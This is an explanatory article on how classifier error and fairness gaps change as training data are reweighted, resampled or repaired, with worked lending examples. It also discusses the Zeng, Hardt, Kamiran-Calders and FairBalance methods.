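# How fairness and accuracy change as training data are shifted from an accuracy-optimal to a fairness-optimal distribution

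## What is shifted in such a sweep, and what is measured?

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative, using patterns learned from earlier cases. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to choose patients for treatment. Every classifier makes mistakes, and these often affect one group of people more than another. Researchers in fair machine learning try to reduce this disparity, and they generally find that doing so reduces accuracy somewhat.

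One way to study how much accuracy is lost as a classifier is made fairer is to train a series of models, called a sweep, using the same learning algorithm on different data. Researchers start with the data that give the fewest errors and alter them in steps until a chosen measure of unfairness is as low as they can make it. At each step, they train a new classifier and plot its error against its unfairness.

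Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers and uses a classifier to decide on loan applications. Each record contains the borrower's features, such as income and education, and a label Y, where Y = 1 means that the borrower repaid the loan. The classifier turns an applicant's features into a decision Ŷ, where Ŷ = 1 means that the bank grants the loan. The protected attribute A, such as sex or race, defines the groups that researchers compare when they measure fairness. With two groups, A is 1 or 0.

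The training distribution is the mix of groups, labels and features that the model learns from, after any resampling, weighting or editing. The evaluation distribution is the data on which researchers measure accuracy and fairness. A sweep changes the training distribution at every step, while the evaluation distribution should stay fixed, normally as an unaltered sample of real applicants. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) explains why fair training data do not guarantee fair decisions. If researchers edit the training data until neither features nor labels depend on group, the model's decisions will not depend on group either when it is applied to data edited the same way. But real applicants' features still differ by group, so their approval rates can too.

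### The measures

Four rates do most of the work. Each describes one group a:

- Base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a): the share of the group who would repay.
- Selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a): the share whom the classifier approves.
- True positive rate (TPR), P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a): the share of repayers whom the classifier approves.
- False positive rate (FPR), P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a): the share of defaulters whom the classifier approves.

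The error rate, P(Ŷ ≠ Y), is the share of decisions Ŷ that differ from the recorded label Y, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Both measures treat the recorded label as correct, although past discrimination may have influenced it.

The fairness measures compare these rates between the groups:

- Demographic parity gap = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 0|
- Disparate impact ratio = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate
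- Opportunity gap = |TPR of group 1 − TPR of group 0|
- Equalized odds gap = the larger of |TPR of group 1 − TPR of group 0| and |FPR of group 1 − FPR of group 0|

Perfect parity means a gap of 0 or a ratio of 1.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives to demographic parity, which they thought seriously flawed. In lending, one of their examples, equal opportunity means that people who pay back their loans have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. Equalized odds always allows one, because a perfect classifier has a TPR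 of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, generalized the disparate impact ratio from the four-fifths rule in American employment law (US Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Under that rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. One pair of selection rates can have a smaller gap than another but a worse ratio. For example, rates of 2% and 4% have a gap of 0.02 and a ratio of 0.5, which fails the rule, while rates of 80% and 96% have a gap of 0.16 and a ratio of about 0.83, which passes.

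A sweep that stops at a ratio of 0.8 is following a convention that has less legal weight than its popularity in computer science suggests. According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), the rule is not an appropriate statistical test, and a legal case needs such a test, a suitable comparison population and a causal link before it moves on to defences. The rule also may not last, since the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule in April 2026 that ends its own use of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

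### Two classifiers, one set of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Group 1 has 600 applicants, of whom 360 would repay, so its base rate is 0.6. Group 0 has 400 applicants, of whom 120 would repay, so its base rate is 0.3.

In Setting 1 the classifier is trained on unaltered data. It approves 306 repayers and 36 defaulters in group 1, and 78 repayers and 28 defaulters in group 0. In Setting 2 the classifier is trained on data shifted to close the opportunity gap. It approves 288 repayers and 24 defaulters in group 1, and 96 repayers and 56 defaulters in group 0.

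| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group 1 | 342/600 = 0.57 | 312/600 = 0.52 |
| Selection rate, group 0 | 106/400 = 0.265 | 152/400 = 0.38 |
| TPR, group 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| TPR, group 0 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| FPR, group 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| FPR, group 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Overall error rate | 16.0% | 17.6% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.305 | 0.14 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.46 | 0.73 |
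| Opportunity gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| False positive gap | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The bank turns away 96 good borrowers in both settings, but the split between groups differs. In Setting 1, 54 are from group 1 and 42 are from group 0, while in Setting 2, 72 are from group 1 and 24 are from group 0. The 16 extra mistakes are all loans to people who will default.

Setting 2 is perfectly fair by the opportunity gap. It is much fairer than before by demographic parity, though it would still fail the four-fifths rule. It is less fair by false positive rates, because the gap has doubled and reversed, so defaulters in group 0 now have the better chance of a loan. The change favours group 0, but the classifier's error rate for that group rises from 17.5% to 20%. The fairness-optimal distribution of a dataset therefore depends on the fairness measure, and a study has to specify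 the measure to define the direction of its sweep.

Better modelling would not solve this problem. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) points out that most fairness criteria cannot hold at the same time. In the example, a bank with perfect foresight would approve 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, giving an opportunity gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 0.30. To close the parity gap as well, it would have to make mistakes on purpose. It would make the fewest by approving 60% of group 0 too, which means 120 loans to people it knows will default and an error rate of 12%.

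How much is lost by requiring fairness also depends on how fairness is measured. In a case study of FICO credit scores, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. With a single score threshold for all races, the lender would keep 99.3%.

### From the accuracy end to the fairness end

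The accuracy end of a sweep is the starting distribution, chosen to minimize error. In most studies it is the data as collected, which nobody has shown to be the best possible for accuracy. The fairness end is the final distribution, chosen to minimize one named fairness gap, though the smallest achievable gap may be well above zero.

A single number, the sweep parameter, sets how far the data have moved from the accuracy-optimal distribution toward the fairness-optimal one. A study might take eleven evenly spaced values of it, build a training set for each, train a model from scratch on each set, and test all the models on the same applicants. Plotting each model's error against its fairness gap gives the trade-off curve. The sweep parameter is on neither axis, and equal steps in it can produce very unequal steps along the curve, with most of the movement in one or two of them.

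A sweep can also overshoot, so that the gap shrinks to zero and then reopens with the other group ahead. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) follows a common practice and uses the absolute size of the disparity. On such a plot, an overshooting curve turns back at zero, and readers need the signed gap to tell which group is ahead.

Evaluation data that shift along with the training data can easily produce a misleading trade-off curve. Suppose the classifier from Setting 1 is tested, without retraining, on applicants among whom group 0's base rate is 0.6 instead of 0.3, and that its TPR and FPR in each group stay the same. Its selection rate in group 0 rises from 0.265 to 0.43, so the demographic parity gap falls from 0.305 to 0.14, exactly as in Setting 2. The error rate rises from 16% to 19%. Both changes come from the test data,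 since the model is the same. The opportunity gap, which compares only repayers, stays at 0.20.

### Dominance and the frontier

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. When the measures are error and the opportunity gap, neither setting in the table dominates the other, because Setting 1 has the lower error and Setting 2 has the smaller gap. Setting 2 would dominate a third model with 18% error and an opportunity gap of 0.05, which is worse on both measures. If the false positive gap replaces the opportunity gap, Setting 1 dominates Setting 2, with 16% error and a gap of 0.05 compared with 17.6% and 0.10. A bank that cared only about error and the false positive gap would then have no reason to consider Setting 2.

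The frontier is the set of results that cannot be improved on one measure without worsening the other. In a finished study, one can find it by removing from the plot every model that another model dominates. Theorists use the term for the limit across all possible classifiers for a given population. Zeng and colleagues write this limit as a function T(δ), the lowest error rate among all classifiers whose fairness gap is at most δ. T can never rise as δ grows, because a looser cap on the gap still allows every classifier that met the tighter one. They also proved that T is convex for measures such as the demographic parity gap and the opportunity gap, so each further cut in the gap raises the lowest possible error rate by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size.

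The Bayes-optimal classifier is at the most accurate end of this frontier. It has the lowest error possible for someone who knows the data distribution fully, and it approves an applicant whenever the probability of repayment is at least one half. The trade-off curve from a real sweep can reach the theoretical frontier or lie on the worse side of it, with more error for the same gap. The curve can go past the frontier only by chance in the evaluation sample.

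Wilms and Heitz show that the frontier depends on the population, what the decision maker values and the chosen fairness score, but not on the method used to build the classifier. A sweep over training data therefore faces the same limit as any other method. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate that limit using only each person's group and probability of a positive label, so researchers can see how far their own models fall short of it.

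Some papers use nearly the same name for a different object. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), the frontier is based on a model's accuracy in each group separately. Its main reference points are the best model for each of the two groups and the fairest model. Such a frontier cannot be overlaid on a plot of overall error against a gap in approvals.

### Shifting data, adding a penalty, moving a threshold

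Researchers shift the training distribution in three main ways. Some change the label rates within groups, for instance by copying the records of group 0 borrowers who repaid and dropping some records of those who defaulted. The sweep parameter is then the tilt t, with t = 0 for the original data. Some change the feature values, for instance by moving both groups' incomes toward a common distribution by a repair amount r that runs from 0 to 1. Others change only the group shares, by varying the mixture weight m given to the smaller group.

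A fairness penalty changes the training objective instead of the data. Training then minimizes error + λ × fairness gap rather than error alone. At λ = 0 this is the same as ordinary training, and as λ increases, more accuracy is given up for a smaller gap. Zeng and colleagues note that fairness gaps often do not vary smoothly with a model's parameters, which makes them hard to optimize at scale.

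The third option is to move the decision thresholds after training. The bank trains one model to estimate each applicant's probability of repayment, then sets a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed such adjustments because they don't change the existing training process.

Sharma and colleagues start from the result that, when the true probabilities are known, penalizing the demographic parity gap is equivalent to shifting each group's cut-off away from one half. If group 1 has the higher selection rate, its cut-off becomes 1/2 + λ/(2π₁) and group 0's becomes 1/2 − λ/(2π₀), where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. With the example's shares of 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, a penalty weight of λ = 0.12 moves the cut-offs to 0.60 and 0.35 respectively. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because each additional approval there changes its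 selection rate more. Zeng and colleagues found a rule for resampling the training data under which ordinary training recovers these same classifiers.

The table is consistent with this. Between Setting 1 and Setting 2, the TPR and FPR both fall in group 1 and both rise in group 0, as they would if the bank raised the threshold for group 1 and lowered it for group 0. Nobody could tell from these numbers alone whether the bank had shifted its data, added a penalty or moved its thresholds.

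With limited data and imperfect models, the methods give different results. Retraining on different data can change how a model ranks applicants within a group, but moving a threshold cannot. A threshold sweep also needs only one trained model, whereas a data sweep needs a new one at every step, and each new model adds some random variation.

To apply a separate cut-off to each group, the bank must also use an applicant's group when it decides, which the law may forbid. A model trained on shifted data does not need that information to make a decision, but it may still treat the groups differently. In an example from Wilms and Heitz, a model trained for fairness had no access to the protected attribute and still ended up with a different threshold for each group. Other features can stand in for the attribute if they correlate with it closely enough.

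## What curve results from changing the label rates within each group?

The simplest way to shift a training distribution is to reweight the records without changing any borrower's features or label. If repayers in group 0 of the lending example get more weight and defaulters in that group get less, the model will approve more borrowers from group 0.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, described a widely used method of this kind, reweighing. They give each record a weight that makes group and label independent in the training data:

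weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination of group and label would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. In the paper's small example, employers hired four of five men and two of five women. The formula gives each hired man a weight of 0.75, the rejected man 2, each hired woman 1.5 and each rejected woman 0.67. With these weights, the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes.

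Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also proposed resampling the four combinations of group and label, which enlarges two of them and shrinks the other two. Duplicating and dropping records close to the decision boundary worked best, reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. In all their experiments, they changed only the training data, not the test data.

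Reweighing has no setting to adjust. *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019) uses it partly because it "requires no hyperparameters". The data determine all four weights, so reweighing produces one new training distribution, one model and one point on the plot rather than a curve. The gap at that point may not be zero.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured how much that one point narrows the gaps between groups. In their simulations, 10% of group B had some event, such as an illness, while group A's rate was 7%, 10% or 13.5%. They ran each set-up 3,000 times, training on 7,000 records with and without the weights and testing on 3,000 others. Reweighing cut the demographic parity gap from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when group A's rate was 13.5%, and from 3.8 to 1.7 points when it was 7%. The gap in the share of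 true cases that the model missed shrank much more, from 10.3 to 2.1 points at the higher rate and from 15.8 to 2.6 points at the lower.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for all six types of classifier tested, but errors moved between groups. When group A was a 20% minority with the higher event rate, the share of its true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement in parity came from group A doing worse, and the rest from the other group doing better. When the higher-rate group was the 80% majority, its decline accounted for 15% of the improvement.

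Ionescu and colleagues also explained why small groups move so much. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), written logit p. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in a group:

shift = logit(overall base rate) − logit(group's base rate)

The overall base rate is always closer to the larger group's, so the smaller group gets the larger shift. In the simulations, the group with the higher rate moved by −0.26 when it was the minority and by −0.07 when it was the majority. The formula is exact only in large samples and when the regression has the right form, but the higher-rate group lost more as a minority than as a majority under every classifier.

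### Fair Up- and Down-Sampling

A researcher needs shifts of adjustable size to trace a whole curve. Zeng and colleagues provide these with a resampling rule they call Fair Up- and Down-Sampling. They found the rule by working backwards from the best classifier's group thresholds to the training data that would produce those thresholds.

The rule has one parameter, the tilt t. For demographic parity, the threshold for group a is

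Hₐ(t) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2pₐ)

where pₐ is the group's share of the population and 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. These are the cut-offs that Sharma and colleagues derived from a fairness penalty, with t in place of the penalty weight λ. (One corollary in the paper prints the formula without the 2 in front of pₐ. This looks like a slip, since the paper's general theorem gives the version above.)

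The training data are built by multiplying the number of positives in group a by 1 − Hₐ(t) and the number of negatives by Hₐ(t), then rescaling the totals. The mix of features within each of the four combinations of group and label does not change. At t = 0 all four multipliers are 1/2, so the training data have the original distribution.

The proof that this works takes a few lines. Take an applicant from group a whose probability of repaying is η in the original data, so that the odds of repayment are η/(1 − η). Resampling multiplies the repayers with this applicant's features by 1 − Hₐ and the defaulters by Hₐ. Any rescaling of the whole group cancels out of the odds, which become

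η/(1 − η) × (1 − Hₐ)/Hₐ

The ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier for the resampled data approves when these odds are greater than 1, which happens when η/(1 − η) > Hₐ/(1 − Hₐ), or equivalently when η > Hₐ. A bank that trains on these data in the usual way and keeps the cut-off of one half therefore applies the thresholds H₁ and H₀ to real applicants.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 records. Group 1 has 4,200 repayers and 2,800 defaulters, and group 0 has 900 repayers and 2,100 defaulters. The groups' shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and their base rates are 60% and 30%. At t = 0.06 the thresholds are

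- H₁ = 0.5 + 0.06/1.4 = 0.543
- H₀ = 0.5 − 0.06/0.6 = 0.40

| | Original share | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 0.42 | 0.457 | 0.192 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 0.28 | 0.543 | 0.152 |
| Group 0, repaid | 0.09 | 0.600 | 0.054 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 0.21 | 0.400 | 0.084 |

The share of repayers falls from 60% to 0.192/0.344 = 55.8% in group 1 and rises from 30% to 0.054/0.138 = 39.1% in group 0. If the bank keeps 7,000 records for group 1 and 3,000 for group 0, it drops 293 repayers and duplicates 293 defaulters in group 1. In group 0, it duplicates 274 repayers and drops 274 defaulters.

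A group 0 applicant with a 45% chance of repaying has a 55% chance according to the resampled data and gets the loan, while a group 1 applicant whose chance drops from 52% to 48% in that data is refused. Both decisions go against the more likely outcome, which is why the method lowers accuracy.

### The shape of the curve

To trace the whole curve, the example needs some features. Suppose the bank sees each applicant's group and one credit score. Among repayers the score follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and among defaulters the mean is −1. These distributions are the same in both groups. The ideal classifier then gives these results:

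| Tilt t | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Repayers in training data, group 1 | Repayers in training data, group 0 | Demographic parity gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 0.347 | 14.9% |
| 0.06 | 0.543 | 0.400 | 55.8% | 39.1% | 0.284 | 15.1% |
| 0.12 | 0.586 | 0.300 | 51.5% | 50.0% | 0.212 | 15.8% |
| 0.18 | 0.629 | 0.200 | 47.0% | 63.2% | 0.121 | 17.1% |
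| 0.235 | 0.668 | 0.108 | 42.7% | 77.9% | 0.001 | 19.7% |

As t increases, the threshold rises for group 1 and falls for group 0, so nobody in group 1 gains a loan, nobody in group 0 loses one, and the gap falls at every step. The error rate rises because both thresholds move away from one half, and everyone between one half and the new threshold gets the decision that is more likely to be wrong. Zeng and colleagues proved in general that the signed gap never rises with t and that the error never falls as t moves away from zero.

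The sweep is useful only until the gap reaches zero. In this example, raising t past 0.30 is not useful whatever the gap, because at 0.30 the threshold for group 0 is zero and the training data contain no defaulters from that group.

At t = 0.12 the two groups have almost the same share of repayers in the training data, but the gap is still 0.212. To close it, the bank has to train on data in which 78% of group 0 repays, compared with 43% of group 1. This is because real applicants from group 0 still have lower scores on average, and the tilt has to make up for that too.

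Reweighing stops well short of this. It would give both groups a repayment rate of 51%, resulting in thresholds of 0.590 and 0.292, a gap of 0.205 and an error rate of 15.9%. Those thresholds correspond to t = 0.127 for group 1 and t = 0.125 for group 0. Because these values are nearly equal, reweighing is almost exactly on the best curve, at a little over half the full range of t. The remaining gap is consistent with the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, in which about half the gap remained.

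As the gap shrinks, each further unit of reduction adds more error. The rise in error divided by the fall in the gap is 0.03 for the first step in the table, then 0.09, 0.15 and 0.21. Each ratio is close to the average value of t over its step, and the slope of the ideal curve at any point is exactly t.

The next group 1 applicant to lose a loan as t increases has probability H₁ of repaying, so refusing the loan adds 2H₁ − 1 = t/p₁ expected mistakes. One fewer approval lowers the group's selection rate in proportion to 1/p₁, so the added error per unit of gap closed is t. The next group 0 applicant to gain a loan adds 1 − 2H₀ = t/p₀ expected mistakes and narrows the gap in proportion to 1/p₀. The added error per unit of gap closed is again t.

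The error added per unit of gap closed is thus the same in both groups, which makes the thresholds optimal. If it were higher in one group, the bank could reach the same gap with fewer mistakes by moving that group's threshold less and the other's more. The added error per unit starts at zero, since the bank could approve or refuse the first affected applicants with equal accuracy. It then rises with t, which makes the curve convex. Zeng and colleagues express this as a bound, in which cutting the gap from δ₂ to δ₁ raises error by at least t(δ₂) × (δ₂ − δ₁) and at most t(δ₁) × (δ₂ − δ₁), where t(δ) is the tilt that gives a gap of δ.

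This also explains the steady accuracy that Ionescu and colleagues observed. When the label rate is 13.5% in a minority that makes up 20% of the data and 10% in the majority, reweighing corresponds to a tilt of only about 0.03. At that tilt, accuracy falls by at most about 0.03 points for each percentage point of the gap closed, so closing two points lowers it by at most about 0.06 points, which is easy to miss. Such a result does not show that closing the rest of the gap would reduce accuracy at the same low rate.

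A method that changes only one group cannot match this curve. FAWOS, an oversampling method by Salazar and colleagues, adds synthetic records of positives in the disadvantaged group and leaves the other three cells unchanged. In the lending example, suppose the bank adds enough group 0 repayers to raise the group's share to 60%. Ignoring any distortion from the synthetic records, this gives a gap of 0.202 and an error rate of 16.3%, while the tilt reaches the same gap with an error rate of 15.9%. When Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on real data, FAWOS lost more accuracy at every level of disparity.

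The overall error rate does not show how much the groups differ. From the accuracy end of the curve to the fairness end, the error rate rises from 13.9% to 26.5% in group 0, but only from 15.4% to 16.8% in group 1. Most of the new mistakes are loans to people in group 0 who will default. Whether these loans benefit the group depends on how a default affects the borrower, which neither axis of the plot measures.

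The sweep also passes close to equal opportunity before it reaches demographic parity. The opportunity gap is 0.168 at t = 0, with group 1 ahead, and falls to 0.007 at t = 0.12. When approval rates match, the gap is 0.145, with group 0 ahead. A bank that wants people who would repay to have equal chances of approval in both groups would do best to stop near t = 0.12.

### Aiming at other measures

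For the opportunity gap, the threshold formula becomes

Hₐ(t) = pₐ₁/(2pₐ₁ − (2a − 1)t)

where pₐ₁ is the share of the whole population who are in group a and would repay. At t = 0.06 the example's thresholds are 0.538 and 0.375. The multipliers are still 1 − Hₐ for positives and Hₐ for negatives, and the proof is unchanged. There is a similar formula for the gap in false positive rates.

Equalized odds is harder because it limits two gaps at once, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. Zeng and colleagues showed that the best classifier still has one threshold per group, but the thresholds depend on two parameters, one for each gap. A single parameter is enough in populations where fixing one gap brings the other within the limit. Otherwise, both parameters have to be adjusted together.

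With more than two groups, there is again no single tilt. Under demographic parity, each group has its own parameter tₐ and a threshold of 1/2 + tₐ/(2pₐ), and the parameters sum to zero. The proof covers only exact parity. A researcher running a sweep over five ethnic groups therefore has to choose a path to the fairness-optimal distribution, and the theory does not yet establish which intermediate points are optimal.

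### Resampling, cost weights and thresholds

A bank can reach the same ideal classifier without resampling by weighting some mistakes more heavily than others during training. Give a wrongly approved loan in group a a loss of Hₐ and a wrongly refused one a loss of 1 − Hₐ. For an applicant who repays with probability η, the expected loss is Hₐ(1 − η) from approval and (1 − Hₐ)η from refusal. Approval has the lower expected loss exactly when η > Hₐ, the same rule as before.

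Moving the decision thresholds after training applies H₁ and H₀ directly. Resampling, cost weighting and group thresholds therefore all trace the same curve when data are unlimited.

Zeng and colleagues tested all three in a simulation. They drew features from normal distributions that differed by group and label, trained logistic regressions on 10,000 records and tested them on 5,000. Logistic regression was the right model for these data, so it had every chance of success. For the opportunity gap, the results were as follows:

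| Target gap | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with resampling | Gap with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.302 |
| 0.2 | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 0.745 | 0.744 | 0.101 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.017 |

The best possible accuracy falls by more at each step, as expected on a convex curve: 0.4 points over the first, 0.8 over the second and 1.4 over the third. Cost weighting and group thresholds gave the same accuracy as resampling to within 0.001.

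For demographic parity, the best possible accuracy falls by 0.7, 1.0 and then 0.9 points. The last drop is slightly too small for a convex curve, though rounding to three decimals could explain it. With resampling, the trained models lost 0.7, 1.1 and 1.3 points, and at a target of zero they were half a point below the stated optimum. The four cell probabilities in the paper add up to 1.09 rather than 1, so anyone repeating the simulation would need to check its settings against the published code.

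### Hitting a target on real data

A bank may want a particular gap rather than the whole curve. Since the gap falls as t rises, the bank can find the right tilt by bisection. It tries a value in the middle of the range, checks whether the gap is too large or too small, discards the half that cannot contain the right tilt, and repeats. Zeng and colleagues did this on several standard datasets. To limit random variation, they adjusted the previous sample at each step instead of drawing a new one.

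The task in the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is gender. The task in COMPAS is to predict whether an offender will reoffend, and the researchers compared white and non-white people. They trained small neural networks on 70% of each dataset, tested them on the rest and repeated this 50 times with different random splits. The table gives the average demographic parity gap with resampling, and the standard deviation in brackets.

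| Adult, target | Adult, achieved | COMPAS, target | COMPAS, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 (0.005) | 0 | 0.030 (0.024) |
| 0.04 | 0.038 (0.012) | 0.06 | 0.056 (0.029) |
| 0.08 | 0.075 (0.012) | 0.12 | 0.111 (0.037) |
| 0.12 | 0.121 (0.011) | 0.18 | 0.169 (0.036) |
| 0.16 | 0.154 (0.010) | 0.24 | 0.227 (0.035) |

On average, the method came within about 0.01 of every target above zero, but single runs on COMPAS were much less reliable. At a target of 0.06, the standard deviation was 0.029, so one run could easily have ended up at 0.03 or 0.09. A researcher who trained only one model per step might well have seen neighbouring points in the wrong order.

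To save time, the researchers trained each network for a quarter of the planned period and then updated t 15 times as training continued, instead of training a new model from scratch for each value of t. The results show that the tilt can control the gap, but they are weaker evidence about how a separately trained model would behave at each value of t.

### What the ideal result assumes

The proof that resampling recovers the best classifier assumes unlimited data, among other conditions, and Zeng and colleagues leave finite samples to future work. With few records, resampling can copy the same people many times. In the lending example, the fairness end needs group 0 to be 78% repayers, but the bank has only 900 repayers in that group. To keep 3,000 records for the group, it would have to use each repayer about 2.6 times and discard more than two-thirds of the defaulters.

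The model must also be flexible enough to learn the best classifier for the resampled data. Resampling shifts the log-odds of everyone in a group by the same amount, so a logistic regression with a term for group membership can match the shift exactly if it fitted the original data correctly. Other models may not be able to, and a change that should affect only one group will then also alter predictions for the other.

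A more technical condition is that almost nobody has an estimated probability exactly at a threshold. If the features are a few yes-or-no questions, hundreds of applicants may have the same estimated probability. Moving the threshold past that probability changes all their decisions at once, and the gap jumps. To reach a target gap between its values before and after the jump, the best classifier has to decide some of those cases at random.

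The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the classifier knows each applicant's group when it makes a decision. If the law forbids this, the model can only work from the other features. Zeng and colleagues showed that the best threshold for demographic parity then depends on q, the probability that someone with the applicant's features belongs to group 1:

threshold = 1/2 + t(q − p₁)/(2p₁p₀)

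In the example with t = 0.06, the threshold is still 0.543 for an applicant whose features clearly indicate group 1 and 0.40 for one whose features clearly indicate group 0. For an applicant with q = 0.5, it is 0.471. The threshold now depends on which group an applicant resembles, so a member of group 0 with features typical of group 1 must meet the higher threshold.

Fairness can require giving up far more accuracy when the classifier can't see the group. Suppose the bank in the example sees only the credit score. At t = 0 it applies the same cut-off to everyone, with a gap of 0.205 and an error rate of 15.9%, the same as after reweighing. But the score has the same distribution in both groups among repayers, and also among defaulters, so any classifier that approves repayers at a higher rate than defaulters will also approve a larger share of group 1. Closing the gap completely therefore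 requires approving repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The best classifier that does this approves everyone and has an error rate of 49%, compared with 19.7% when the bank can use the group.

Hiding the group from the model also changes how the bank must resample. When the model has the group as an input, it in effect solves a separate problem for each group. Doubling every record in group 0 doesn't change the odds within that group, so the groups' shares of the training data don't affect the ideal result. The bank can keep them at 70% and 30% or choose other shares. When the group is hidden, people from both groups with the same features are pooled, and increasing one group's share moves the pooled odds towards that group's repayment rate. The bank must then rescale all four cells by the same constant, which in the example gives shares of 28.6% for group 0 and 71.4% for group 1.

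The simulations by Ionescu and colleagues don't test this case. The other features in the simulations were independent of group, so the models could tell the groups apart only from the group variable. The researchers note that doctors often remove race from clinical models, and that reweighing may then have different effects. The simulated labels were also accurate by design. If records undercount one group's true cases, the same shift may correct an error.

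### Balanced labels and equalized odds

In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) used the same kind of weights but aimed for equalized odds and assumed that the labels were correct. Their method weights the records so that every group has equal numbers of positives and negatives. It works with several protected attributes at once by treating each combination, such as non-white women, as a group.

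Yu and colleagues argue that equal label rates are necessary for equalized odds if one changes only the weights. They also argue that a one-to-one balance guarantees that a smoothed version of the average odds difference is exactly zero on the training data. The average odds difference is the mean of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, and the smoothed version uses the model's predicted probabilities instead of its final decisions. They report that FairBalance significantly improved equalized odds on eight real datasets, with little or no harm to the model's performance, and that it did better than existing methods.

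Balancing the labels sets each group's threshold equal to its base rate, by the same argument as for the tilt. In the lending example the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.3, so the bank approves anyone more likely to repay than their group's average. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.841 and a false positive rate of 0.159, which satisfies equalized odds exactly. The error rate is 15.9% and the demographic parity gap is 0.205, almost the same as with reweighing. The two methods give such similar results because 51% of all borrowers in the example repay. With an overall rate near 10%, as in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, a one-to-one balance would lower both groups' thresholds to about 0.1 and produce many more false positives.

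Success in the example also depends on the score being equally informative for both groups. Suppose the mean score in group 0 is 0.5 for repayers and −0.5 for defaulters, perhaps because the bank has less information about that group. With balanced labels, group 0 has a true positive rate of 0.691, which is 0.15 lower than group 1's, and a false positive rate of 0.309, which is 0.15 higher. Repayers in group 0 are therefore worse off than those in group 1, and defaulters are better off. The two differences cancel out, so the average odds difference is zero, but the equalized odds gap is 0.15.

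Like reweighing, FairBalance produces a single model and has no parameter for reducing that gap further. The two-parameter thresholds of Zeng and colleagues can close the gap, but only by making decisions in group 1 less accurate or partly random, because no threshold on the weaker score can match what the bank achieves in group 1.

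## What curve results from moving the groups' features toward a common distribution?

Unlike reweighting, repair edits the records themselves. It moves the groups' feature values toward a common distribution and leaves each person's group and label unchanged. The repair amount r is 0 for the original data and 1 when both groups' features follow that distribution.

### Matching people by rank

Feldman and colleagues explained repair with invented scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they have the same rank within their groups. (The paper puts them at the 95th percentile, but in a normal distribution they would be nearer the 98th.) Repair gives both 625,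 the midpoint of their scores. After repair changes everyone's score this way, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

In symbols, Fₐ(x) is the share of group a with a value of x or less, and Fₐ⁻¹(u) is the value at rank u in that group. The common distribution C takes the median of the groups' values at each rank, which is the midpoint when there are two groups. A person in group a with value x then receives

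repaired value = C⁻¹(Fₐ(x))

Of all possible targets, C has the smallest total earthmover distance to the groups. This distance is the average amount that people's values must move to turn one distribution into another.

Full repair of a single feature never reverses the order of two people in the same group. It also makes it impossible to guess someone's group from the repaired value, so any classifier that sees only this value selects people from each group at the same rate. Repair is therefore a way to achieve demographic parity rather than equal opportunity, and the opportunity gap can grow as the amount of repair increases.

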